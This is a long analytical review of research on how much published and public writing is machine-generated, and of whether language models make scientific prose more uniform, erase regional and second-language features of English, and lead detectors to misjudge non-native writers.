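In law, Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, sampled 200 complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) a year from US federal civil cases. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged machine-written text in 1% of them in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With a sample of 200, the 2026 figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms can't explain the rise, although Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls AI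 detection "a suspect research method".

The sample mixes lawyers' complaints with those of people representing themselves, who aren't legal experts. *The New Pro Se* (2026) covers only people representing themselves, and flags complaints using marker words, sentence length and vocabulary. After subtracting the rate from before chatbots, it flags 13.9% of complaints that weren't written on a standard form. Neither figure measures lawyers' briefs alone.

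Medicine has the same gap. The biomedical estimates describe journal articles and can't be extended to the notes doctors write about patients.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. In the first months of 2026 it flagged an average of 5% of the text in an American document and 7% in a Chinese one. The highest figures included 13% for China's internet regulator and 11% for its science ministry, while the highest American figure was 10%, for the US Army's journal *Military Review*. Pangram flagged nothing in the White House science office's releases, but there were only five in that period. Few independent tests have measured Pangram's accuracy on Chinese. Press offices seem to have adopted language models earlier. *Computational Approaches to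 Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by late 2024 models had produced or modified nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones.

In journalism, outside experts appear to use models more than staff reporters do. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion articles in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, 6.4 times the rate for their news articles. Many of the flagged pieces were by guest contributors, including senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates. Among a selected group of reporters, the flagged share rose from about zero before 2023 to over 40% in 2025, but the group was not representative of reporters in general.

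## Has scientific prose become more alike since 2022?

Scientific prose has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but a change that affects everyone doesn't make papers more alike. For example, *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that abstracts in several fields increasingly use longer words and score as harder to read. These are changes in the average, and they don't show whether abstracts now differ less from one another.

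Two large studies from the second half of 2026 address how much scientific writing varies, and they seem to disagree. One found that writing is converging, while the other found that science has mostly followed its earlier trends.

### The spread between abstracts

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues tracked three collections of text from January 2018 onward: 80,238 arXiv abstracts, 318,490 stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts, and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of American local news sites. The abstracts all come from computational linguistics and computer vision, two branches of computer science that adopted language models early, so they can't represent science as a whole.

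The researchers scored each text on five features. Four describe its vocabulary: the type-token ratio, the number of words that occur only once, the chance that two words drawn at random are the same, and how evenly the text uses its different words. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, which tends to be longer in convoluted sentences. For each month they calculated how much each feature varied across texts, then averaged the five variances. A low average means that the month's texts were similarly complex.

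They then fitted this line to the monthly results:

variance = *a* + *b* × (time) + *c* × (1 after ChatGPT's launch, 0 before) + *d* × (time since launch)

The arXiv abstracts were already converging before ChatGPT launched, with a trend (*b*) of −0.0008. Any sudden jump at the launch (*c*) was too small to distinguish from zero, but the trend then changed by −0.0014 (*d*), making the decline almost three times as steep (−0.0022). Reddit stories had no clear trend before the launch and converged after it.

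The news result is weaker. Variance on Patch had been rising slightly, dropped abruptly at the launch and then drifted down (p = .049 for the drift). The abrupt drop is odd, since few local reporters could have changed their writing within weeks. The Patch data also end in November 2023, only a year after the launch.

Sourati and colleagues also used a Granger test to check whether the share of machine-written text in past months helped predict the variance. This test does not establish that the share caused changes in the variance. The share helped for arXiv (p = .036) and Reddit (p = .002) but not for Patch (p = .114). They suggest that newsroom editing may have protected the news articles, but the short series seems a better explanation, since they chose Patch partly because its articles are less regulated than those of bigger outlets.

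These prediction tests depend on Binoculars, a detector that flags text as machine-written when it is unusually predictable to a language model. Binoculars rarely flags human writing in benchmark tests, but nobody has systematically evaluated it on text that a person wrote and a model polished, which is probably common in journals. The fall in variance doesn't depend on any detector, but vocabulary scores depend on text length, so they would probably become more alike if abstracts became more alike in length.

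### The same texts before and after a model rewrites them

A trend over time can't show what caused it, so Sourati and colleagues also had three models rewrite 1,000 arXiv abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. The researchers gave the models a dozen instructions, such as "rephrase", "polish" and "make it more concise". The table gives the variance in writing complexity, in thousandths, for two of these instructions.

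| | arXiv abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini Pro, fix the grammar | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3.5, fix the grammar | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3, rephrase | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3, fix the grammar | 11.1 | 6.9 |

The reported statistically significant reductions in variation ranged from 21% to 50%, but arXiv abstracts became more varied when Llama 3 fixed their grammar. Gemini's rephrasing of the Reddit stories had an effect small enough to be due to chance. Models therefore usually reduce the differences between authors, but how much depends on the model and the request. The grammar prompt also told the models to make any other necessary revisions, so the results don't show what light proofreading would do.

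Scientists in 2026 use much newer models than the three tested, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the newer ones reduce variation in prose more or less. Each of the three also edited each text once, with no author to reject its changes.

The rewriting also removed some clues about the writers. The researchers trained classifiers on original texts to predict traits such as the party, gender and age group of members of Congress from their speeches, or students' personalities from their essays, and then ran the classifiers on rewritten versions. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms, fell by about 0.06 on average.

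- For party, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing would get 0.49.
- For age group, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, where guessing would get 0.24, so the clue almost vanished.

The errors leaned in particular directions. Rewritten texts more often looked like the work of older, male or Democratic authors.

It isn't clear how much information the rewriting destroyed. The classifiers were trained on unedited prose, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar style. Classifiers trained on rewritten texts might detect some of the same traits through other clues. Some of the lost correlations between words and traits were also tiny to begin with. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for instance, fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, but that was enough to make it no longer statistically significant. None of these texts were research papers, so the result is only suggestive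 about expert writing.

### Vocabulary, topics and structure in 2.5 million papers

Bekkerman and colleagues studied full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They merged forms of common English words, such as "show" and "showed", and tested whether the frequency trend of each of the resulting 14,484 words changed after 2022. They found that 796 words surged, including "underscore", "establish" and "exhibit"; 71 rose and then fell; and 199 declined, including "good", "happen" and "kind". Word use changed most in computer science and least in mathematics.

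The 1,066 affected words are 7% of the common words they tested, which isn't negligible. They call the affected vocabulary negligible because papers contain many millions of distinct words, but that total includes every string of letters and digits, however rare, so the common words are a fairer comparison. The change also appears in the body of papers. On arXiv, the top 20 surging words rose from 0.24% to 0.55% of the words in abstracts, and from 0.11% to 0.25% in the body text. Both shares a little more than doubled, so studies that look only at abstracts don't exaggerate the relative growth.

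Vocabulary richness within papers, averaged by discipline, showed no statistically significant break in 2022. But the test would miss a modest change, because it used eleven yearly averages, only three of them after 2022, and required a p-value below .01. The trend became more positive after 2022 in all five disciplines, though in mathematics richness still fell very slightly. The changes in mathematics and physics just missed the threshold, with p-values of .012 and .013. These results don't suggest that language models made vocabulary poorer.

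Bekkerman and colleagues also measured the distance between papers' topics by comparing the technical terms in random pairs. The distance barely changed in mathematics and physics. Computer science papers have been getting closer together for a decade, though the trend slowed slightly after 2022. Growing interest in language models may explain the convergence, since "language model" rose from the field's 970th most common term in 2015 to its 28th in 2025.

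The results for health and life sciences are harder to interpret. When the researchers compared all the words in the papers, distances shrank more than four times as fast after 2022 as before. When they compared only technical terms and removed 105 stock phrases, most of the decline disappeared, so they attribute it to publishers' boilerplate. But the removed phrases include "study design", "statistical analysis" and "data collection", which can describe what researchers did. The filter may therefore have removed some real convergence along with the licensing statements. Even after the filtering, one test on the health papers favoured a faster decline by about seven to one, though that result vanished without the 2025 data. The researchers write that, with three years of data after 2022, their tests "bound a faster decline rather than rule it out".

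Convergence is clearest in the structure of papers. Among 437,980 computer science papers, the share with at least eight of nine standard sections, such as "Related Work" and "Experiments", rose from 5% to 30%. The share that follow the same seven-section order rose from 1% to 19%. The average introduction shrank from 2,141 words to 1,236, and most sections became more uniform in length. These trends were well under way before ChatGPT's release, which didn't visibly interrupt them.

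### Why both results can be right

Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts differ from one another in complexity, while Bekkerman and colleagues measured how rich the average paper's vocabulary is. The average can rise while texts become more alike, as in the three doctors' summaries of a drug trial. This happened in Sourati's data after ChatGPT's release, when the average of the complexity features went up and their variance went down.

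Bekkerman's other main measure does compare papers with each other, but by topic, so replacing "show" with "underscore" in every paper would barely change the distance between their technical terms. It is therefore quite possible that, in computer science, topics have been converging more slowly since 2022 and style more quickly. The two teams also studied different texts, with one using abstracts from two branches of one discipline and the other using full papers from five disciplines. An easy, direct check would be to measure how widely papers' scores on Bekkerman's richness measure vary around the average each year.

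The studies agree on timing more than their titles suggest. Both found convergence in computer science that began years before 2022, so language models can't have started it, though they may have sped up part of it. *More of the same?* (2026) supports this reading. It compares papers with a fixed-size sample of recent work and reports that a growing share contain passages close in meaning to something in the sample, but that the matches themselves did not get much closer. Similarity was already growing before language models spread, and the biggest rise coincided with their spread. Like other measures of similarity, this one mixes style with topic.

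### A test on one conference over 44 years

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* covers 14,262 papers from the human-computer interaction conference CHI, published from 1982 to 2026, a period long enough to show how much the writing ordinarily changes. Average word length hardly moved for four decades, then began to rise around 2022. Reading ease on the Flesch scale, where lower scores mean harder text and anything under 30 counts as very difficult, fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 18.6 in 2026. Most measures of wording changed more between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 than between any earlier pair of three-year periods.

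The shift goes beyond new topics. A classifier that used only function words, such as "of" and "the", distinguished papers from before and after 2024 with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The same test with a dividing line at 2014 scored 0.58. The clearest sign of a recent paper is fewer uses of "of", as when "adaptation of the user interface" becomes "user interface adaptation".

The researchers conclude that CHI prose did not homogenize, and say this contradicts Sourati and colleagues. Most of their evidence doesn't bear on the disagreement. Vocabulary grew 19% richer and sentence length varied as much as before, but both are measured within single papers. The classifier's result fits either view, because a field's prose can change a lot in the same direction without its papers becoming more alike.

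One measure tests convergence directly. For each year, the researchers drew 25 CHI papers, cut each to its first 2,000 words, and calculated the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of them. They then averaged the share over 60 draws. It was 0.37–0.41% through the 2010s, 0.42–0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and 0.39% in 2026. The increase began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT on their submissions, and it disappeared in 2026, when use was probably highest. This is fair evidence that language models haven't filled CHI papers with stock phrases.

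It is weaker evidence about subtler convergence. The measure counts a phrase the same whether two papers use it or all 25 do, and a model's habits ought to produce more of the widely shared phrases. The researchers list this as the flaw most worth fixing. The 2026 figure also comes from a single conference, CHI, which changed in other ways too. It dropped its page limits in 2021 and more than doubled in size between 2021 and 2026, which brought in many new authors.

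Their work also shows how easily boilerplate can produce a false trend. In an earlier version of the phrase count, 20 of the 25 papers sampled from 2020 shared text from the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 6% of the 2019 papers. The uncorrected figures showed phrase-sharing falling in recent years, when it had risen.

### Which authors converge, and what readers notice

A field-wide average may hide differences between groups of authors. Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, used over 627,000 arXiv papers and trained classifiers to recognize the style of ChatGPT-revised text. They found that language models were making academic writing more alike, and that style shifted most among early adopters, men, non-native speakers and junior researchers.

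Some of the convergence could, however, come from how the abstracts were sorted. The classifiers pick out abstracts that resemble ChatGPT's revisions, and texts that resemble the same thing tend to resemble one another. The classifiers also learned from GPT-3.5 output, and the abstracts date from 2021 to 2023, so the results describe the first year of adoption and may not hold for later models.

In another computational linguistics study, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared 37,760 papers from two periods, 2020 to 2022 and mid-2023 to 2024. In the later papers, formal words had replaced plain ones, such as "utilize" for "use", "comprehensive" for "good" and "subsequently" for "then". To test whether language models could explain this shift, they asked colleagues and students which prompts they used to improve their writing, then had GPT-3.5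 apply those prompts to 3,000 paragraphs from 2022 papers. The rewritten paragraphs also had longer, more complex words.

They also had a less varied vocabulary, which conflicts with the rise in variety at CHI. The two results differ in field, measure and model, so it is hard to know which difference explains the conflict. Newer models may use a wider vocabulary than GPT-3.5 did, and most of the increase at CHI came after 2023, when GPT-3.5 was no longer the obvious choice.

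Miletić and Falk then asked 20 experts to rate original and model-improved texts. The experts generally found the improved versions easier to understand and more exciting, even though they also expressed negative views of language models. This pilot study used 200 pairs of texts and probably measured first impressions more than usefulness.

Scientific prose could keep converging even if nobody wants it to. An expert who sees that a language model's edits have made a paragraph clearer has a good reason to accept them, but can't see that thousands of other paragraphs have changed in the same way. Any harm would show up only when someone compares many papers.

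### The life cycle of marker words

Some of the words most associated with chatbots became common and then faded. At CHI, authors used "delve" 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Bekkerman and colleagues found the same rise and fall in "realm", "endeavor" and "intricate". But "underscore" kept rising at CHI, from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. Of the 17 published marker words that *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* tracks, eleven had more than doubled by 2024, and only six were still at that level in 2026.

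In 2024, "delve" was nearly as common in papers that never mentioned language models (0.59) as in those that did (0.76), so papers that quote chatbots don't explain the spike in its use.

The fall probably happened because companies trained newer models to use these words less, or because authors learned to delete them. The CHI researchers favour the first explanation. They argue that authors who wanted to hide their use of a model would have dropped all the well-known markers, yet "underscore" kept rising. That is reasonable but not decisive, since "delve" was mocked much more than "underscore", and an author might delete only the word that people laugh at. Bekkerman's team thinks both played a part.

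A word list from 2024 is a poor guide to convergence in 2026. Counting "delve" would suggest that authors have returned to their own ways of writing, when many may have switched to the same newer words. The decline of plain words like "good" and "happen" gets less attention than the popularity of "delve", but it may be harder to reverse, because authors can delete a word that looks wrong but have to remember the original draft to notice that a model removed one.

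## Are regional and second-language features disappearing from published research?

Most studies of convergence pool authors from every country, so they can't show whether authors in Seoul or Milan are losing the distinctive features of their English. A few studies compare countries or language groups instead.

### Distance from American abstracts

*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.65 million English-language articles from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author at an institution in a non-English-speaking country. The researchers used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to turn each title and abstract into an embedding, then averaged its similarity to every article from the same field and year whose authors all worked in the United States. The resulting scores averaged 0.82, with a standard deviation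 of 0.03.

To guess which articles a language model had helped write, the researchers started with 65 words and stems, such as "delv-" and "intric-", and kept those whose frequency in a field had at least quadrupled between 2021 and 2024. They flagged any article with at least one of these words in its title or abstract, which was about 6% of the sample.

Filimonovic and colleagues compared articles from the same journal and year. In 2022, flagged articles were already closer to American ones than unflagged articles were, by 0.004. Hardly anyone was using a chatbot to write papers then, so this gap mostly reflects authors who chose the flagged words themselves. The gap was the same in 2021, but it grew to about 0.006 in 2023 and 0.008 in 2024.

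An extra 0.004 is small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Having a coauthor in an English-speaking country was associated with an increase of 0.003. The change was larger for teams from a single country (0.005) than for international teams (0.003), and larger in engineering (0.005) than in the social sciences (0.002). Among single-country teams, it was slightly larger where the national language is far from English. This is roughly what we would expect if authors use models in place of a fluent colleague, and it fits the heavier use of models in countries such as South Korea and China. Filimonovic and colleagues also report a stronger effect in lower-impact journals, but the estimates for lower- and higher-impact journals both round to 0.004, so any difference is tiny.

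The flags are crude. Judging by Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates, the unflagged group probably contains many model-edited articles, which would make the measured effect too small. But when the researchers applied a stricter test, requiring two marker words and dropping articles with only one, the convergence vanished in 2023 and was weaker in 2024. A cleaner sample of model-edited articles should show a stronger effect, unless prose full of marker words is itself unlike American prose.

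The flagged articles also come from different people in different years. Those from 2021 were written by authors who liked the word "intricate", while many of those from 2024 were written by authors who used a chatbot. The study doesn't follow individual authors over time, so part of the change could come from who adopted the tools.

Another problem is that the embeddings mix topic with style. In the life sciences, similarity to American articles fell in 2023, probably because researchers everywhere had been writing about Covid and then stopped. When medical papers were excluded, similarity rose. Comparing articles within the same journal and year removes much of this problem, but two articles in one issue can still cover quite different topics.

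Greater similarity to American abstracts wouldn't show that prose is becoming American, even if the similarity were measured perfectly. Averaging an article's similarity to every American article is the same as comparing it with one average American article. (For embeddings scaled to length one, the mean of *a*·*b* over many *b* equals the dot product of *a* and the mean of *b*.) An abstract that became vaguer and more typical would probably move closer to the average American abstract, and to the average German one too. Filimonovic and colleagues tried three other American benchmarks, including one from 2021 that ChatGPT can't have affected, and got similar results. They didn't try a benchmark from another country, which would have shown whether the movement is toward American writing in particular.

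### Guessing an author's first language

Utami and Sasano built their native-language classifiers on two open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They tested the classifiers on 50 computational linguistics abstracts per language group from each of three periods: before good machine translation, after good machine translation but before chatbots, and after chatbots. The accuracy figures below cover all eight groups, and the other rows give the Qwen3 classifier's F1 scores for single groups.

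| | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen3 | 0.728 | 0.650 | 0.633 |
| Accuracy, Gemma 3 | 0.718 | 0.628 | 0.590 |
| British English | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Most of the decline came before language models. Out of 400 papers per period, the Qwen3 classifier classified 291 correctly in the first, 260 in the second and 253 in the third. For both classifiers, only the first drop is statistically significant. But with samples this small, the later difference of seven papers is consistent with anything from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 8, so the data can't rule out a real effect of chatbots. Utami and Sasano also had too few old papers by Korean authors and duplicated some to reach 50, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

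Chinese authors remained easy to recognize. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese authors may rely on Chinese models, which could change prose differently from American ones, but the study has no data on which tools these authors used.

Two classifiers identified British English much less reliably in later papers. The Qwen3 classifier recognized 28 of the 50 British papers from the first period, 16 from the second and 14 from the third. The Gemma 3 classifier's F1 score for British English fell from 0.57 to 0.24, and it labelled most of the British papers it missed as American. Both results suggest a loss of national features, but they differ on how much of it happened after 2022.

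The classifier doesn't only mislabel papers as American, however. The Qwen3 classifier's precision and recall for 2023–2025 imply that it labelled about 106 of the 400 papers as Korean and 85 as American, when there were 50 of each. Researchers worldwide are surely not adopting a Korean style. A likelier explanation is that the Korean training abstracts differ from the rest in some other way, such as being more recent, so the classifier is partly detecting recent writing. If so, the overall fall in its accuracy is weaker evidence that native-language traces are disappearing.

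A second experiment avoids some of these problems by keeping the authors fixed. Utami and Sasano had three models rewrite the test abstracts, with three prompts ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement of fluency. They never tested a classifier on text rewritten by the model it was built on. On abstracts from before 2016, the Qwen3 classifier's F1 score fell from 0.73 to 0.37 or 0.46, depending on the rewriter, a much larger drop than between real papers of different periods. After GPT-4o's rewriting, this classifier correctly identified 11% of the British abstracts, down from 56%.

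Utami and Sasano treat this as an upper bound, since few authors give a language model a whole abstract and accept its output unchanged. They also averaged the scores over the three prompts, so the results don't show whether proofreading alone would remove the traces.

### How much does the amount of editing matter?

Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of light and heavy editing in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*. They took 450 short essays by English learners with nine different first languages, masked names and places, and asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's first language. It was right 88.9% of the time on the original essays. Accuracy was 84.2% after an automatic tool made only the corrections that grammar required, and human correctors had nearly the same effect. Accuracy fell to 64.9% when GPT-4o mini corrected the grammar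 with no limit on its changes, and to 28.7% when it paraphrased the essays.

One Hindi speaker wrote that every English learner "searches the way how to learn english". The minimal correction, "searches for the way to learn English", is still slightly odd, and the free correction is "searches for ways to learn English". The paraphrase, "seeks ways to improve their skills", sounds the most fluent but no longer mentions learning English.

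Learners leave many more traces of their first language than published scientists do, so these percentages won't carry over to journals, but their order probably will. A biologist who asks only for corrections to her use of articles and verbs may keep most of what is distinctive in her prose, while one who asks for a rewrite may keep little. Asking a chatbot to correct grammar falls somewhere in between.

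Uluslu and colleagues also found that, in uncertain cases, GPT-4o often guessed Spanish, while a Qwen model tended to guess Chinese. A classifier's wrong guesses can therefore reflect its own bias more than a shift in the prose toward the guessed language.

### American English or a new register?

The evidence that language models default to American English is strongest for spelling, vocabulary and set phrases. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared how often short phrases appear in American and British books, and used the difference to score texts. Their method correctly classified 93% of news passages from the two countries. They then had ten models answer factual questions in about 50 words. When the prompt asked just for English, the method classed 69% to 79% of each model's answers as American. When the prompt asked for British English, the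 method still classed 42% to 70% as American. One of the models least responsive to that request was from a British company.

Their method has only two labels, so it must label prose that is neither American nor British as one or the other. Short answers to trivia questions are also quite different from journal articles. Still, British English has dictionaries, publishers and an enormous written record. If users can't reliably get a model to write British English by asking for it, Indian or Nigerian English will probably be harder to get.

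*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) compares machine-written statistics reports with expert writing and with student reports from before chatbots. The machine text differed from both. It had longer words, more present participles, such as "analyzing", and more nominalizations, which are nouns made from other words, such as "flexibility" from "flexible". Experts used more of the present tense and more passives that don't name who did the action than either the students or the models.

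*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an excess of participle clauses and nominalizations for almost every model and kind of writing it covers. In academic prose, the models also split more infinitives and joined more phrases with "and". Miletić and Falk found more negations and adverbial clauses in papers after their model rewrote them. Utami and Sasano also interpret European authors' declining use of articles as a drift toward "a neutral LLM-preferred register" rather than toward native English.

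Both descriptions could be right, because they apply to different features. An Australian's edited paper may end up with American spelling and with noun phrases denser than most Americans would write. The new register is also partly familiar, because scientific English had already been growing denser for a long time. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) suggests that models help non-native authors match these "compressed norms". That would make it easier for them to publish in journals, but it would also make the norms harder to question.

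Ugwuanyi adopts Christian Mair's phrase "standardisation paradox" for the possibility that English is becoming both more uniform and more varied, since models also learn from Englishes all over the world. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence from research papers mostly supports the claim that English is becoming more uniform. There is little evidence on Indian or Nigerian English in journals, because the large studies either leave these varieties out or don't measure their features.

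### The dispute over "delve"

Authors may also drop features of their own English because readers have begun to associate them with machines. According to the Nigerian news site TheCable, Paul Graham defended his tweet about "delve" by saying that people use certain words only in writing, when they want to sound clever. A better explanation, from one of the replies Ugwuanyi collects, is that people who learned English from books and at school use many "written-first" words, even in ordinary emails.

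The same month, the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern proposed that "delve" is common in Nigerian business English and that ChatGPT picked it up from low-paid African workers who helped train chatbots. Hern meant to criticize how companies treat these workers. Ugwuanyi objects both to the factual claim and to the phrase "the final indignity", which Hern used for the prospect that African English would now sound like a machine.

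The corpus data give the Nigerian theory little support. In the online news collection that Ugwuanyi searched, "delve into" was most frequent in countries such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. That collection runs from 2010 to the present, so chatbots may have affected the ranking. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had spiked in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT overuses. They searched for these words in the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most national varieties, and found that they weren't especially common in any variety.

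Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in written Nigerian English as in an American collection. But the Nigerian figure comes from five hits in 400,000 words. Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words, and a single "delve" usually belongs to two pairs, so the five hits may be only three uses of the word. Chooi also compared two generations of Meta's Llama models, released before and after a large annotation company closed its platform in Nigeria. The later chat model used "delve" at least as often as the earlier one, which is some evidence against the theory that models picked up the word from Nigerian annotators, although these counts are also very small.

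The Nigerians' complaint can be valid even if the theory is false. If "delve" is ordinary in the formal English that Nigerian schools teach, a Nigerian applicant who writes it can be suspected of using a language model, whether or not Malaysians write it more.

### Do detectors penalize non-native writers?

Detection software can spread this suspicion much further than a tweet. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* includes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly labelled as AI-generated more than half of the essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost never mislabelled essays by American eighth-graders. Detectors of that time tended to flag predictable prose, and writers with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When ChatGPT reworked the TOEFL essays' vocabulary to sound more native, the detectors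 flagged far fewer of them, so the students could have lowered their risk of a false accusation by using ChatGPT.

The result describes older detectors and models, and both have since changed. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, responded that its own tool falsely flagged non-native writers significantly more often only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin had an interest in giving this answer, and most journal abstracts would fall under its exception. The paper also notes that autistic writers may face a similar problem, though the evidence is so far anecdotal.

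Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, before and after professional editing. About half of the documents were academic manuscripts, and many of the rest were application essays. The table shows how often five of the detectors flagged documents from 2018 to 2022, for which almost any flag must be a false alarm.

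| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |

Binoculars, the detector that Sourati and colleagues used to track machine-written text, does very well here. The highest rates are partly an artifact, because Park and colleagues applied the same cutoff to every detector instead of tuning each one. They had no documents by native speakers, so a detector that flags 93% of these documents might flag native speakers' documents just as often. They also didn't test any commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

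The clearest finding is that human editing made documents look less machine-written to MAGE but more so to Fast-DetectGPT, even though company rules barred the editors from having AI rewrite anything. Heavier editing generally produced bigger shifts. An author in Hanoi whose honest manuscript gets flagged therefore can't tell whether paying for an editor would clear it or make things worse.

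## Why does a shared model pull different writers toward one style?

An experiment that gives a language model to some writers and not others can show how the model affects writers more directly than trends in published papers can.

### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Each wrote three short pieces in English, about a favourite food, public figure and festival, plus an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 of the 118, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

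The average embedding similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. That increase doesn't show which group's writing had changed, so the researchers also compared the assisted writers of each country with the unassisted writers of the other. Suggestions brought Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of unassisted Americans, but brought Americans' writing only 0.12 closer to that of unassisted Indians. This is consistent with suggestions pulling writers toward American norms, though both shifts are small. The significance tests also overstate the certainty because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

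The emails give stronger evidence. Classifiers could tell Indian from American writers 82.9% of the time when the writers worked alone, but only 60% when they had suggestions. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. An unfamiliar style might explain the drop in the rewriting experiment by Sourati and colleagues, but it can't explain this one, because Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the assisted emails. That classifier had only 65 emails to learn from, though.

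People have little reason to mention Indian food or festivals in an email about leave, so the suggestions probably changed how they wrote as well as what they wrote about. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because errors fell by a similar amount in both countries' writing.

The content changed too. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. Most Indians ignored these suggestions and kept typing, but their descriptions often lost detail. One who wrote about Diwali without help mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one with suggestions wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Someone writing about biryani without help described the Malabar style, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while someone with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". Different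 people wrote these descriptions, so the comparisons only illustrate the change.

Indian writers' vocabulary became more varied with suggestions, and about as varied as the Americans'. As with the three doctors' summaries, the more varied texts were also more alike. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) found no fall in vocabulary diversity between 2018 and 2024, even though the share of words typical of chatbots rose by half. Its measures apply to one article at a time, so they may have missed articles becoming more alike.

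### Why one experiment reports both 10% and 53% erasure

The rewriting of "do the needful" comes from an experiment in which Navneet and colleagues had five models rewrite 1,490 emails, tweets and news texts. The texts were Indian (601), Singaporean (261), Nigerian (89) and, for comparison, American (539). They listed 108 regional markers, such as "revert back", "Respected sir" and the Singaporean particle "lah", and counted how many remained after rewriting.

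They report that the models erased 10.26% of the markers on average and 53.1% by another measure, which has a different denominator. The 1,490 texts contained only 624 markers in total, so at least 866 texts had nothing to erase. Judging by the sample sizes, the 10.26% is an average over every output, with texts that had no markers treated as having lost none.

Five models each processed 624 markers, for a total of 3,120. When the prompt asked for text that was "more professional and grammatically correct", they dropped 1,657 of them, or 53.1%. The average over all texts under that prompt was 11.6%, about what we would expect if a little over a fifth of the texts contained markers and lost half of them. The 53.1% is therefore the better estimate of how often a regional expression disappears.

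Politeness markers such as "kindly" were erased most often, at 71.5%, compared with 56.3% for grammatical features such as "discuss about" and 37.1% for regional vocabulary. Some of this erasure followed from the prompt, since most American and British editors would count "discuss about" as an error.

All five models were small and open, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the much larger models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Even among the five, Mistral-7B erased nearly six times as much as Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B's output was the least similar in meaning to the original texts, which makes its good score hard to interpret.

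### Frequent words and frequent varieties

A language model predicts its training text best when its probabilities match the frequencies in that text. Suppose that people writing work emails use "reply" 92% of the time and "revert", with the same meaning, 8% of the time. A model that copied these frequencies would still write "revert" 8% of the time.

Chatbot software usually doesn't sample words in proportion to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature can make likely words even likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales them to total 100%, which cuts "revert" to under 1%. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely words. At 0.9, the value Navneet and colleagues used, the software keeps only the most likely words needed to cover 90% of the probability. "Reply" alone covers 92%, so "revert" never appears.

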